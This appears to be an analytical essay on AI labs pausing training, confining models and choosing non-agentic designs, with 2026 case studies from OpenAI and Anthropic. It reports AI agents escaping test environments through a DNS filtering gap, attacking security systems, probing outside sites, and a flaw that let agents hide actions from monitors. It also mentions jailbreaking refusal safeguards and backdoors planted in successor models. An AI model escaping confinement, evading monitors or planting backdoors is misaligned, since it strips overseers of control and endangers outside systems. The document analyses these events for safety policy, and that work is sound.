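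- Stopping reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well, suits a company whose training systems aren't secure. Models at this stage often run code and use tools, which gives them chances to break out.
- Stopping internal use suits a company that is afraid of what a finished model could do inside its own network. It disrupts the most work, because safety researchers have to run the model too.
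- Holding back a release limits misuse by customers and costs sales, but the company can go on making its models more capable. It is closer to confinement than to a pause.

A pause must last at least as long as the safety work takes, but a company that wants to stay in front can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. If the work will take longer than that, the company should decide before it pauses whether to fall behind or restart with the work unfinished. It should also write down a condition for restarting that somebody else could check, such as "when outside testers have tried for two weeks to reach the internet from our training systems and failed", rather than "when we are satisfied".

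### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the nearest rival is *L* months behind and the leader stops completely. If the rival keeps up its usual pace, it draws level after *L* months. But some of its progress may come from copying or learning from the leader. If that share is *s*, the rival slows to 1 − *s* of its usual pace and draws level after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a three-month lead and *s* equal to one half, that is six months.

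A six-week delay uses up about 46% of a three-month lead if there is no spillover, and about 23% if the spillover share is one half.

| Lead | Months until the rival draws level, *s* = 0 | Months until the rival draws level, *s* = 0.5 | Lead left after six weeks, *s* = 0 | Lead left after six weeks, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 2 | none | 0.3 months |
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 1.6 months | 2.3 months |
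| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 5.6 months | 6.3 months |

The columns for *s* = 0.5 are probably too generous. A rival three months behind can still learn from three months of the leader's past work, so it may not slow down at all until it has nearly caught up. The share is also likely to be smaller for the leading American companies than for Chinese ones. A company planning a pause would be safer using *L* itself. It should also allow for error in *L*, because rivals have unreleased models. A company that thinks it is three months ahead but is really one month ahead will come out of a six-week pause in second place.

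Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping. If the leader continues at a fraction *v* of its usual speed, the rival catches up after *L*/((1 − *s*)(1 − *v*)) months. With the same three-month lead and a spillover share of one half, the rival takes a year to catch up if the leader drops to half speed, compared with six months if the leader stops.

### OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026

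OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it hardened its training environments and extended its monitoring. This pause appears to have ended before the company announced it.

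OpenAI's second stated reason, besides the attack, was early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the company's "critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Some work stayed on hold for much longer than two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research projects involving Astra or hacking were still on hold until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September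 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. Its only figure is for the new monitoring, which continues after the pause and takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

It is hard to tell how much the pause improved safety. OpenAI used decoy targets to test whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, so the two-week summer pause can explain only a small part of the difference.

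On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another agent escaped confinement. It was training on search tasks and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and reached a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more attack testing. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

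The wider pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which implies that OpenAI counted from the day of the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause a few hours after a disclosure on Friday, 25 September. If that is right, only the one affected run stopped for the full 11 days, and everything else stopped for about six. Condon also links the pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer, whereas OpenAI's own report attributes it to the escape of 20 September.

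OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it restarted. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can find and remove a real danger during a short pause, but it also suggests that the August pause had left much undone.

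There is little outside confirmation. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found several other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

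### Anthropic's delay, November 2026 to January 2027

No incident prompted Anthropic's pause. The company told investors first, disclosing in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next base model by over a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company's stated reason was to protect model weights from theft. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

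Amodei announced the delay publicly on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, and gave a second reason for it, the quality of the model's alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Perhaps alignment became a reason only after the filing, or perhaps the lawyers who wrote the prospectus saw no need to mention it.

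Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that do pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). It is now using the delay to move more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes is less impressive than it sounds, because it doesn't show how serious the issues were, and Amodei himself says that AI-driven searches are finding flaws on this scale across the industry. Moving senior people off capability research is a better sign of sincerity, since the company gives up some of that research every day they are away.

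This pause is also partial. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei concedes in a note to his essay that they will make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This makes *v* greater than zero in the lead calculation, so the real loss of lead is less than six weeks, by an amount that only Anthropic can estimate.

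### What rivals did, and what nobody can attribute to the pauses

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent escaped and a few days before OpenAI widened its pause beyond the affected run. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The count of Google's releases comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost of news and commentary, so it may be unreliable.

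None of this shows that rivals exploited the pauses. Training a frontier model can take months, so the models released in October and November were almost certainly in preparation before Anthropic's delay became public. Google's last release also came 12 days before Amodei's announcement, although after the prospectus. Anthropic's example does not explain OpenAI's pauses either, since they came first and followed OpenAI's own incidents.

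Neither company has published an estimate of the users or revenue lost to its pause. A loss would be hard to see this early, because both companies kept selling the products that earn them money, and Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Any loss should come later, if the next model is late and customers leave. Even then, a fall in sales could have other causes, such as a better model from Google or bad publicity about escaped agents.

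The stock market's reaction is no clearer. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported, which hardly suggests that investors expected the delay to be expensive. But Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

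Comparing Anthropic's progress before and after the pause won't settle the matter either. METR, whose staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. If the acceleration continues, Anthropic could lose six weeks and still appear to be moving faster than before the pause.

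### The case against pausing alone

A company's lead is the time it can spend on safety without falling behind. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, has argued that a company that pauses alone and early uses up lead time it will need later. An extra month is worth more when the systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the real problem and may have capable AI models to help them.

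Some invented numbers show how much timing can matter. Suppose a month of pausing lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point now, but by four points when models are near the critical level. A company that uses 1.4 months of its lead to pause now lowers the risk by 1.4 points but gives up a later reduction of 5.6 points. The early pause is better only if the company can regain more than three quarters of the lost time before the critical period.

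The argument for saving a lead until later assumes that the lead will last, but rivals can erase it in the meantime. Some safety work also can't wait. Protection against theft has to be in place before the weights exist, which is a good reason for Anthropic to delay pretraining now. Firms can also wait too long to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that have gone too far past the safety threshold no longer want to.

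Shulman's point had more force against the pause the 2023 open letter called for than it has against the pauses of 2026. OpenAI has since concluded that Astra did reach the company's critical level for hacking, and it is hard to argue that a pause is premature when agents are already breaking out. But a company that expects much more dangerous models in 2027 or 2028 still has a reason to save some of its lead until then.

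Another objection is that pausing moves the work to less careful developers. Customers, engineers and investors can leave for a company that hasn't paused, and that less careful company may reach the critical capability first. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. He also notes that Anthropic's stated position follows from this reasoning, since it asks everyone to slow down, itself included, but won't simply stop if the others refuse.

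Dearnaley's arithmetic is sound if a company leaves the race for good, the race has one winner, and that company is the safer one. It applies much less to a six-week pause. In the earlier example of a careful developer and a reckless one, restraint raised the total risk only when it cut the careful developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to below about 26%. A pause that leaves a company with half its lead probably won't do that. The objection is weaker still where several developers can each cause a disaster, because no single winner determines the outcome.

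### The case for pausing alone

The simplest reason to pause is to spend the time on safety work. OpenAI's September repairs show that this can happen, but some safety work doesn't need a pause. Anthropic, for example, could have looked for its 18,000 security issues during a training run. A pause frees the staff and computing power that the run would have used, and ensures that the run won't produce a stronger model before the repairs are finished. A company judging its own pause should count only the work it could not have done otherwise.

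Rivals may also copy the pause. No developer has yet paused because another one did, so the evidence for copying comes from smaller measures, such as embedded evaluators. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the "Race to the Top", his term for a company's influence on its rivals, still works when that company isn't leading, though less powerfully. In response, Zvi argues that a company can set a good example from second place or a tie for first. If Zvi is right, a company that loses some of its lead by pausing gives up less than Anthropic suggests.

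Another argument is that a company should not do something it thinks is reckless, whatever its rivals do. Managers who believe their chemical plant has a one in ten chance of exploding can't excuse themselves by pointing to a more dangerous plant next door. Amodei accepts a version of this argument, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks it can be, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

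The argument is weaker where only one company can win. Shutting one plant doesn't change whether the neighbouring plant explodes, but a developer that stops may let a worse one win and so make disaster more likely. Supporters can reply that a company is more responsible for the risks it creates than for those it fails to prevent.

Carlsmith's case for restraint combines these considerations and helps show which of them require rivals to cooperate. In his account, safety depends on making systems safer, judging how dangerous they are, and being able to hold back when they are judged too dangerous. A company can do the first two alone. It can also hold back alone while it has a lead over its rivals, but once that lead is gone, it can hold back only by dropping out of the race. Dropping out ensures that the company won't cause a disaster itself, but whether it makes the world safer depends on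 who stays in the race.

In his two-country example, the chance of extinction is 50% if "you" build superintelligence first and 60% if the competitor does. We can extend the example by supposing that the chance would fall to 10% if both waited. Waiting then carries a 10% risk if the competitor also waits and a 60% risk if it doesn't, while rushing carries a 50% risk. Waiting is the better choice if there is more than a one in five chance that the competitor will wait too. So a country without a lead can have good reason to wait even if it isn't certain that its competitor will, as long as there is some chance of it.

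Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause divide in the same way. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do, and it would disappear if everyone paused. Zvi wants him to say whether the other two alone would make him oppose a universal pause. The answer matters to rivals because a company that would refuse even a universal pause isn't waiting for them to agree to one.

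### Whether outsiders can tell that a pause happened

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the same problem applies to most pauses. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, suggests how a company could fake one. After pretraining one set of models, it would naturally spend the next weeks and its computing power on the later stages of training, and it could call this gap in pretraining a pause. Outsiders can also miss the end of a pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to believe that its most capable models were still on hold.

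A commenter called Jacob Young replies that an insider would expose a company that used a public pause as cover for racing ahead. An insider would probably expose a secret training run, but not the case Archimedes describes, where employees would see only the ordinary gap between two runs. The prospectus is stronger evidence because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It supports the claim that Anthropic moved a date by more than a month, but not that the company used the time well.

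The commenter Afterimage argues that Anthropic has little reason to cheat now, since it would lose the trust it has built for a very minor gain, and expects a fake pause only when superintelligence is a few months away. If so, the wish to keep that trust would discourage cheating only until the period when a safeguard is most needed.

Repairs made to a training system during a pause work whether or not outsiders can verify the pause. But a rival in an assurance game will match a pause only if it believes the pause is real, so one that nobody can verify loses most of its influence on others. A company could make its pause verifiable fairly easily by telling outside evaluators the planned start date, how much computing power is set aside for the run and the restart condition before the pause begins. METR's months inside Anthropic suggest this is practical, although the company redacted most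 of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi also reports that the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Signs that a pause is failing

The clearest sign of an ineffective pause is that it leads to no extra safety work. Outsiders can look for staff who have changed teams, flaws the company has fixed and tests it can now pass. Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported some of these. For Anthropic, a good check will be whether the people it moved to safety still work on it in the spring of 2027, after pretraining has begun.

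Quiet catch-up research is harder to detect. A company can halt a big training run and use small experiments to refine its methods, so that the next run starts later but finishes at nearly the same time. Anthropic has at least been open about continuing its smaller research. If its next model arrives roughly on the original schedule, or six weeks late but correspondingly more capable, the pause will have changed the order of the work more than its pace.

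A company may also restart because a rival has released a model, rather than because its safety work is done. Timing alone won't prove this, because the leading companies release models so often that almost any restart will come soon after a release. OpenAI resumed nine days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but it had named its conditions in advance and could list what it had repaired, so there is no need to assume the release hurried it. Anthropic has said only that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If Google releases a strong model that month and Anthropic starts pretraining a few days later without saying what it was waiting for, outsiders will have good reason to think that Google's release determined the timing.

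## Confining systems without rivals

A company that confines a model loses less of its lead than one that pauses, because it keeps working on the next model. Rivals gain ground only to the extent that the lost sales income would have paid for research.

The company also gets much of the benefit itself. An agent that can't reach outside systems can't cause an incident that its maker has to explain to customers and regulators. If criminals can't use a model, their victims have no reason to sue the company that built it. Keeping the weights on locked-down machines protects the public from thieves and stops rivals from getting an expensive model for free.

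Whether these private benefits are enough to make a company restrict its model depends on how much of the harm it pays for. Suppose a company sees a 5% chance each year that somebody will seriously misuse its model. The misuse would cost the company $400 million in repairs and lost customers, and cost other people $4 billion. Restricting the model removes four fifths of the chance and costs $40 million in sales. The restriction saves the company an expected $16 million and everyone else an expected $160 million, so a company that counts only its own money won't adopt it. If courts would make the company pay a quarter of other people's losses, its own expected saving rises to $56 million, which is more than the restriction costs.

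In a part of his November essay that Zvi quotes with approval, Amodei writes that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not excuse them. Both think liability is too weak on its own, partly because shareholders can lose only a limited amount.

Rivals can increase the $40 million in lost sales by offering an equally good model without the restriction. If the loss exceeds $56 million, the company is also better off without the restriction. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Amodei's defence of Anthropic's record, including his claim that competitors already use the company's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

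### What a company can restrict

A company has four things to decide:

- Who gets the model. The company can keep it in house, give it to vetted organisations, or sell the public a version that refuses dangerous requests. This mainly prevents misuse, and the company pays for it in sales.
- Which tools and networks the model can reach. Limits here mainly prevent accidents and escapes, but an agent without internet access is also less useful.
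- Whether the model may help build its successor. A company that forbids this slows its own research.
- Where the company trains and runs the model. Anthropic now requires its staff to use restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports, and is replacing outside software with its own wherever it can. This protects against theft, at some cost in money and convenience.

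Only the third choice directly reduces the speed at which capability grows, so it is the hardest to make alone.

### Keeping a model from the public

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, and a data leak revealed them in March. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It published a 244-page description of the model without putting the model on sale, the first time it had done so, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At that point Anthropic had announced no plan to sell it.

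Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that could use the model to repair software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. WaveSpeed, an AI services vendor, counted roughly 50 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. There was no waiting list for anyone else. Anthropic backed the programme with $100 million in usage credits, which presumably cost it less than their face value, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to the announcements listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

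On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Amodei is referring to this release when he says Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Until then the company had confined such models by limiting who could use them at all. It has continued to confine them since June by limiting what the public version will do and keeping the strongest versions, up to Mythos 5.2 in November, with vetted organisations.

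In a post on 21 October defending his record against Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost a good part of its lead because of the hold, but he gave no calculation. The loss was probably more in the market than in research, since nothing suggests that Anthropic's own staff had to stop using the model. The speed-up that METR measured by the autumn also makes a large loss in research hard to believe.

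It is also uncertain how well the restriction worked. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Every organisation on the list is another place where access can leak. If each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. But a leaked login does less damage than leaked weights, because the company can cancel the login.

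Some restrictions on the public version look more commercial than protective. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, considers it reasonable to give a few users the full model and everyone else a guarded version while security teams catch up. But it criticises Anthropic for weakening Fable 5's help to developers whose technology might compete with the company's own. A company will readily adopt that kind of restriction even if its rivals do not, and it should get no credit for safety when it does.

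Governments can also confine a model. Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5, and it restored access for a set of American organisations only after the US government gave its approval and lifted export controls on the model.

OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra from the start. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Paying customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI set no end date for these limits, but it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

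This costs much less than what Anthropic did with Mythos, because OpenAI could start selling Astra within days. But the protection depends entirely on the refusals. A customer who tricks the public version gets the dangerous ability, whereas ordinary customers had no Mythos model to trick between February and June.

Anthropic is holding models back again. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it is delaying only some of them, until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse are better. The second account fits better with Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement. Amodei calls the delays costly but gives no amount.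 He hasn't named the models or said how good the detection has to be, so outsiders can't yet judge how much the company is giving up.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic makes its own staff wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. Safety researchers are exempt from the wait, but they still can't use the model until the company has approved it for internal use. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment.

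METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how far each 14-day wait sets Anthropic back. If its earlier rate of progress was 1, its present rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, then AI supplies 0.8 of the present 2. Going without all of that for 14 days would set the company back 11.2 days at the old rate, or 5.6 days at the present one. But the rule takes away only the newest model, and staff can go on using the previous one. If the newest model supplies a quarter of AI's contribution, which is a guess, each wait sets Anthropic back about 1.4 days.

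A company can accept that delay without knowing what its rivals will do. In Gan's model, a lab with two competitors would accept a delay of 1.4 days if it cut the accumulated hazard by about 0.4%, but would need a cut of 8.3% to accept a month. The delay grows steeply, though, if each new model brings a big jump in research speed. If the newest model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set the company back a week, and it would lose 42 days over the six generations that Häggström imagines, half the total he counts. So the rule would slow recursive self-improvement even less than he says.

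It makes more sense as time to inspect the model, because all 14 days count for that purpose. Amodei says he wants people to be able to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. But two weeks is short. Anthropic needed about four months, from February to June, before it considered its hacking safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-class models, and a model that hides its faults might take longer to understand than one that is too good at hacking.

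Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the trial is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The likely reason is competition. If a new model doubled research speed, a company that waited 90 days alone would fall 45 days behind a rival that didn't wait, losing about half of a three-month lead. A restriction on customers can last for months without slowing research much, but a long restriction on a company's own researchers becomes a partial pause, which rivals may match or exploit.

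### How long a withheld capability stays scarce

Withholding a model prevents misuse only while criminals have nothing equally good. Confinement does not restrict rivals' systems, so this protection ends when somebody releases a comparable model without the restriction. That model will most likely be open-weight, because nobody can cancel access to such a model and users can strip out its safeguards.

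The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the leading Chinese models are four to seven months behind American releases on hacking tasks. Adding the two months that ChinaTalk allows for the time American companies keep models in house makes the gap six to nine months, measured from when the American model first exists.

Mythos is one case to check this against. Constantin reports that in early October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such models and six months after it announced Mythos Preview. Eight months is within the range, but the comparison is Anthropic's own, and "nearly" leaves room for a gap that matters to a skilled attacker.

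If the range is right, a four-month hold covers roughly half the time in which withholding a model can do any good. Safeguards on the public version then have to cover the remaining two to five months. After that, the safeguards mostly lead criminals to use another model instead.

The estimate could shift in either direction. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models, and a model that only 50 organisations can use gives them little to copy, so a tight restriction may keep the capability scarce for longer. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos about four months after Fable 5 went on public sale, which fits that explanation, but one case can't confirm it. In the other direction, the lag on hacking tasks has shrunk since 2025.

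A company deciding how long to withhold a model needs to know when others will match it at the dangerous task, and general rankings are a poor guide to that. Freedom Bunker puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 0.6 points behind Astra on one index, two months after Astra's release, while Artificial Analysis's index had the same Chinese model 18 points behind Anthropic's best. The company could find out when rivals catch up by running the same hacking tests on every new open-weight release.

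Once criminals can do the same damage with another model, a company that keeps its restriction still avoids being sued over its own. But legitimate users, such as the people who defend hospital networks, lose a good tool and get little protection in return. Relaxing the restriction can then be the right decision.

None of this applies to confinement that guards against the company's own agents. A test environment that an agent can't leave is just as useful after a rival releases an equally capable model.

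### What the incidents of 2026 changed

According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, and that some reached real outside systems.

This strengthened the incentive to confine agents, because companies could now see some of the consequences of failing to do so. OpenAI lost weeks of training. Anthropic had to tell investors about its own incidents in its share prospectus, just before the largest stock market flotation on record. A company deciding how much to spend on secure test environments can now consider actual losses, and it can avoid most such losses whether or not its competitors are careful.

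The incentive has limits. According to the same report, the incidents had done no significant damage by the end of November, so companies have experienced embarrassment and delay but not a disaster. When one company's agent breaks out, lawmakers and the public may also turn against all of them, so a company's care partly benefits its rivals, and their mistakes can harm it however careful it is. Each company will therefore spend less on confinement than would be best for the industry as a whole.

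Anthropic cannot count on its reputation improving much either. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Customers who don't follow these arguments may be more impressed.

### Signs that confinement is failing

A company that widens access to a model soon after a rival's launch gives reason for suspicion, particularly if it hasn't said beforehand what would justify doing so. The companies watch each other closely. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But timing alone can mislead. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) observed that Anthropic's June release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares, while Amodei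 attributes the release to better safeguards. Both could be true. His explanation would be supported by test results showing that the safeguards blocked attacks in June that they had let through in April.

Growth in the list of vetted organisations is harder to interpret. Four times as many members may mean four times as much repaired software. But growth is a bad sign if the newcomers are ordinary customers who neither maintain nor defend important software, or if the company stops checking what they do with the model.

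The exemptions in an internal rule can also grow. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or publishing a log of the jobs that used the new model. The two kinds of work do overlap, since a better method for training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. An embedded evaluator could record how much computing power goes to the new model during each wait and for what purpose. If the exempt share rises from one model to the next while the safety results stay the same, researchers are probably labelling capability work as safety work.

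Definitions can have the same effect. The rule covers models that advance the frontier, so a company could avoid it by calling a strong new model a minor update. The 14-day wait also starts when training ends, so staff might use an unfinished version of the model for research in the last weeks of training. It would then have done much of the work that the rule is meant to delay before the wait began.

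## Choosing non-agentic designs without rivals

A company that confines an agent has to keep the limits working for as long as the agent runs, while one that builds a non-agentic system hopes to need far fewer limits, because the system has no goals that would lead it to push against them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build a non-agentic system called Scientist AI.

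### How Scientist AI works

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data it has seen and gives each one a probability. The inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

Suppose a patient has a fever, and the world model assigns 60% probability to a bacterial infection, 30% to a virus and 10% to a drug reaction. After an antibiotic, the fever would go down within two days in 80% of bacterial cases, 30% of viral ones and 20% of drug reactions. The inference machine would calculate the chance of improvement as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 59%. A doctor could see from the theories why the figure isn't higher and which test would change it.

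Much of what people write is false or self-serving, so the system records only who claimed what. It treats the truth of each claim as a separate unknown with its own probability. Bengio hopes this will lead the system to explain people instead of imitating them, since people lie and have goals of their own.

According to the 2025 paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI has the intelligence but no lasting goals or memory of earlier questions, and it can only return probabilities. It learns to fit a fixed dataset and never gets a reward for what happens in the world after it answers. This rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use to make agents, so the full design requires training a new model from scratch. As a stopgap, Bengio's team plans to adapt existing language models, which would provide weaker assurances.

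Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. They group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training target. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. With *R* at one in a billion and *C* at 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a million.

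They concede that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 10,000 of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They rightly don't rely on independence, because a blind spot for one style of manipulation could cause thousands of those errors. The argument is plausible, but they leave most of the experiments that would test it to later work.

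### What a developer gives up by not building agents

Years before ChatGPT, the writer Gwern made the competitive case against non-agentic designs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives information and leaves people to act on it. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools economically because people are slow. If a person takes up half of a trading system's decision time, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human's judgement once helped, but by about 2007 the human's mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

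Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself and exploring positions not found in human games. Gwern adds that an agent can always do a tool's job by choosing only to answer questions.

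That last point shows that an agent can know as much as a tool, but not that its answers are as trustworthy. A system trained to get results may slant its answers to get them. Go is also an unusually favourable case, since every game ends with a clear score and takes few resources to play. Gwern's own reading list includes a dissent by Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win in the market anyway.

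So far the market has developed as Gwern predicted. Bengio and his co-authors observed in 2025 that the leading companies were focusing on general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It book website, gives the obvious explanation that users want agents and selling them makes business sense. In November 2026 Google was promoting Gemini 4 Neon by its rank on an index of coding agents.

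A company that switches from agents to a system that only advises would lose more revenue the more it relies on agents. Suppose it earns $20 billion a year, 40% of it from agents, and keeps a quarter of that agent revenue after switching. Its total revenue falls by 30%, to $14 billion, and if research spending is proportional to revenue, it also falls by 30%.

The loss of research speed may matter more. By METR's estimates, AI supplies about 40% of Anthropic's current rate of progress. A company that gave up all that help would slow to 60% of its current speed, and a rival three months behind would catch up in seven and a half months. The real loss would be smaller, because a system that only answers questions would still help researchers. The company could also rent a rival's agents to write its code, though it would then be paying for the kind of system it had decided not to build.

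### Bengio's case for prediction without action

Bengio replies that much of what people want from advanced AI doesn't require the AI to act. Programs that predict how proteins fold, for example, have already changed biology without pursuing any goals. Scientists form theories, choose an experiment that would distinguish between them, run it and start again. In the 2025 plan, the system proposes theories and picks the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most, and people run those experiments. This recovers part of the advantage that Gwern attributes to agents, because the system still influences what data it gets next.

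Human approval also slows work much less in some fields than in others. If a laboratory culture takes ten days to grow and a scientist takes half a day to approve the next experiment, removing the approval step speeds the work up by only 5%. If a program writes and tests a piece of code in five minutes and a person takes ten minutes to check it, removing the human check triples the speed. Scientist AI is therefore most competitive in medicine and materials, and least competitive in software, which includes research on AI itself.

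Bengio and his co-authors argue that trust matters more than speed in safety research. An untrustworthy agent that helps to design its successor could insert a back door that nobody notices. A predictor without goals would have no reason to do that, and it could also check the actions that other companies' agents propose. Yet some safety work requires acting. OpenAI's agents found the flaws that the company repaired in September, and they did so by breaking out of its test environments. A predictor might have helped identify where to look, but someone would still have had to try each way out.

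Bengio's team also claims that more computing power makes Scientist AI more accurate and safer, whereas it tends to make today's systems more prone to deception. If that held at full scale, a developer could scale up its systems without taking on more risk, which would remove much of the reason to hold back. So far the claim is mathematical and describes what happens as computing power increases without limit.

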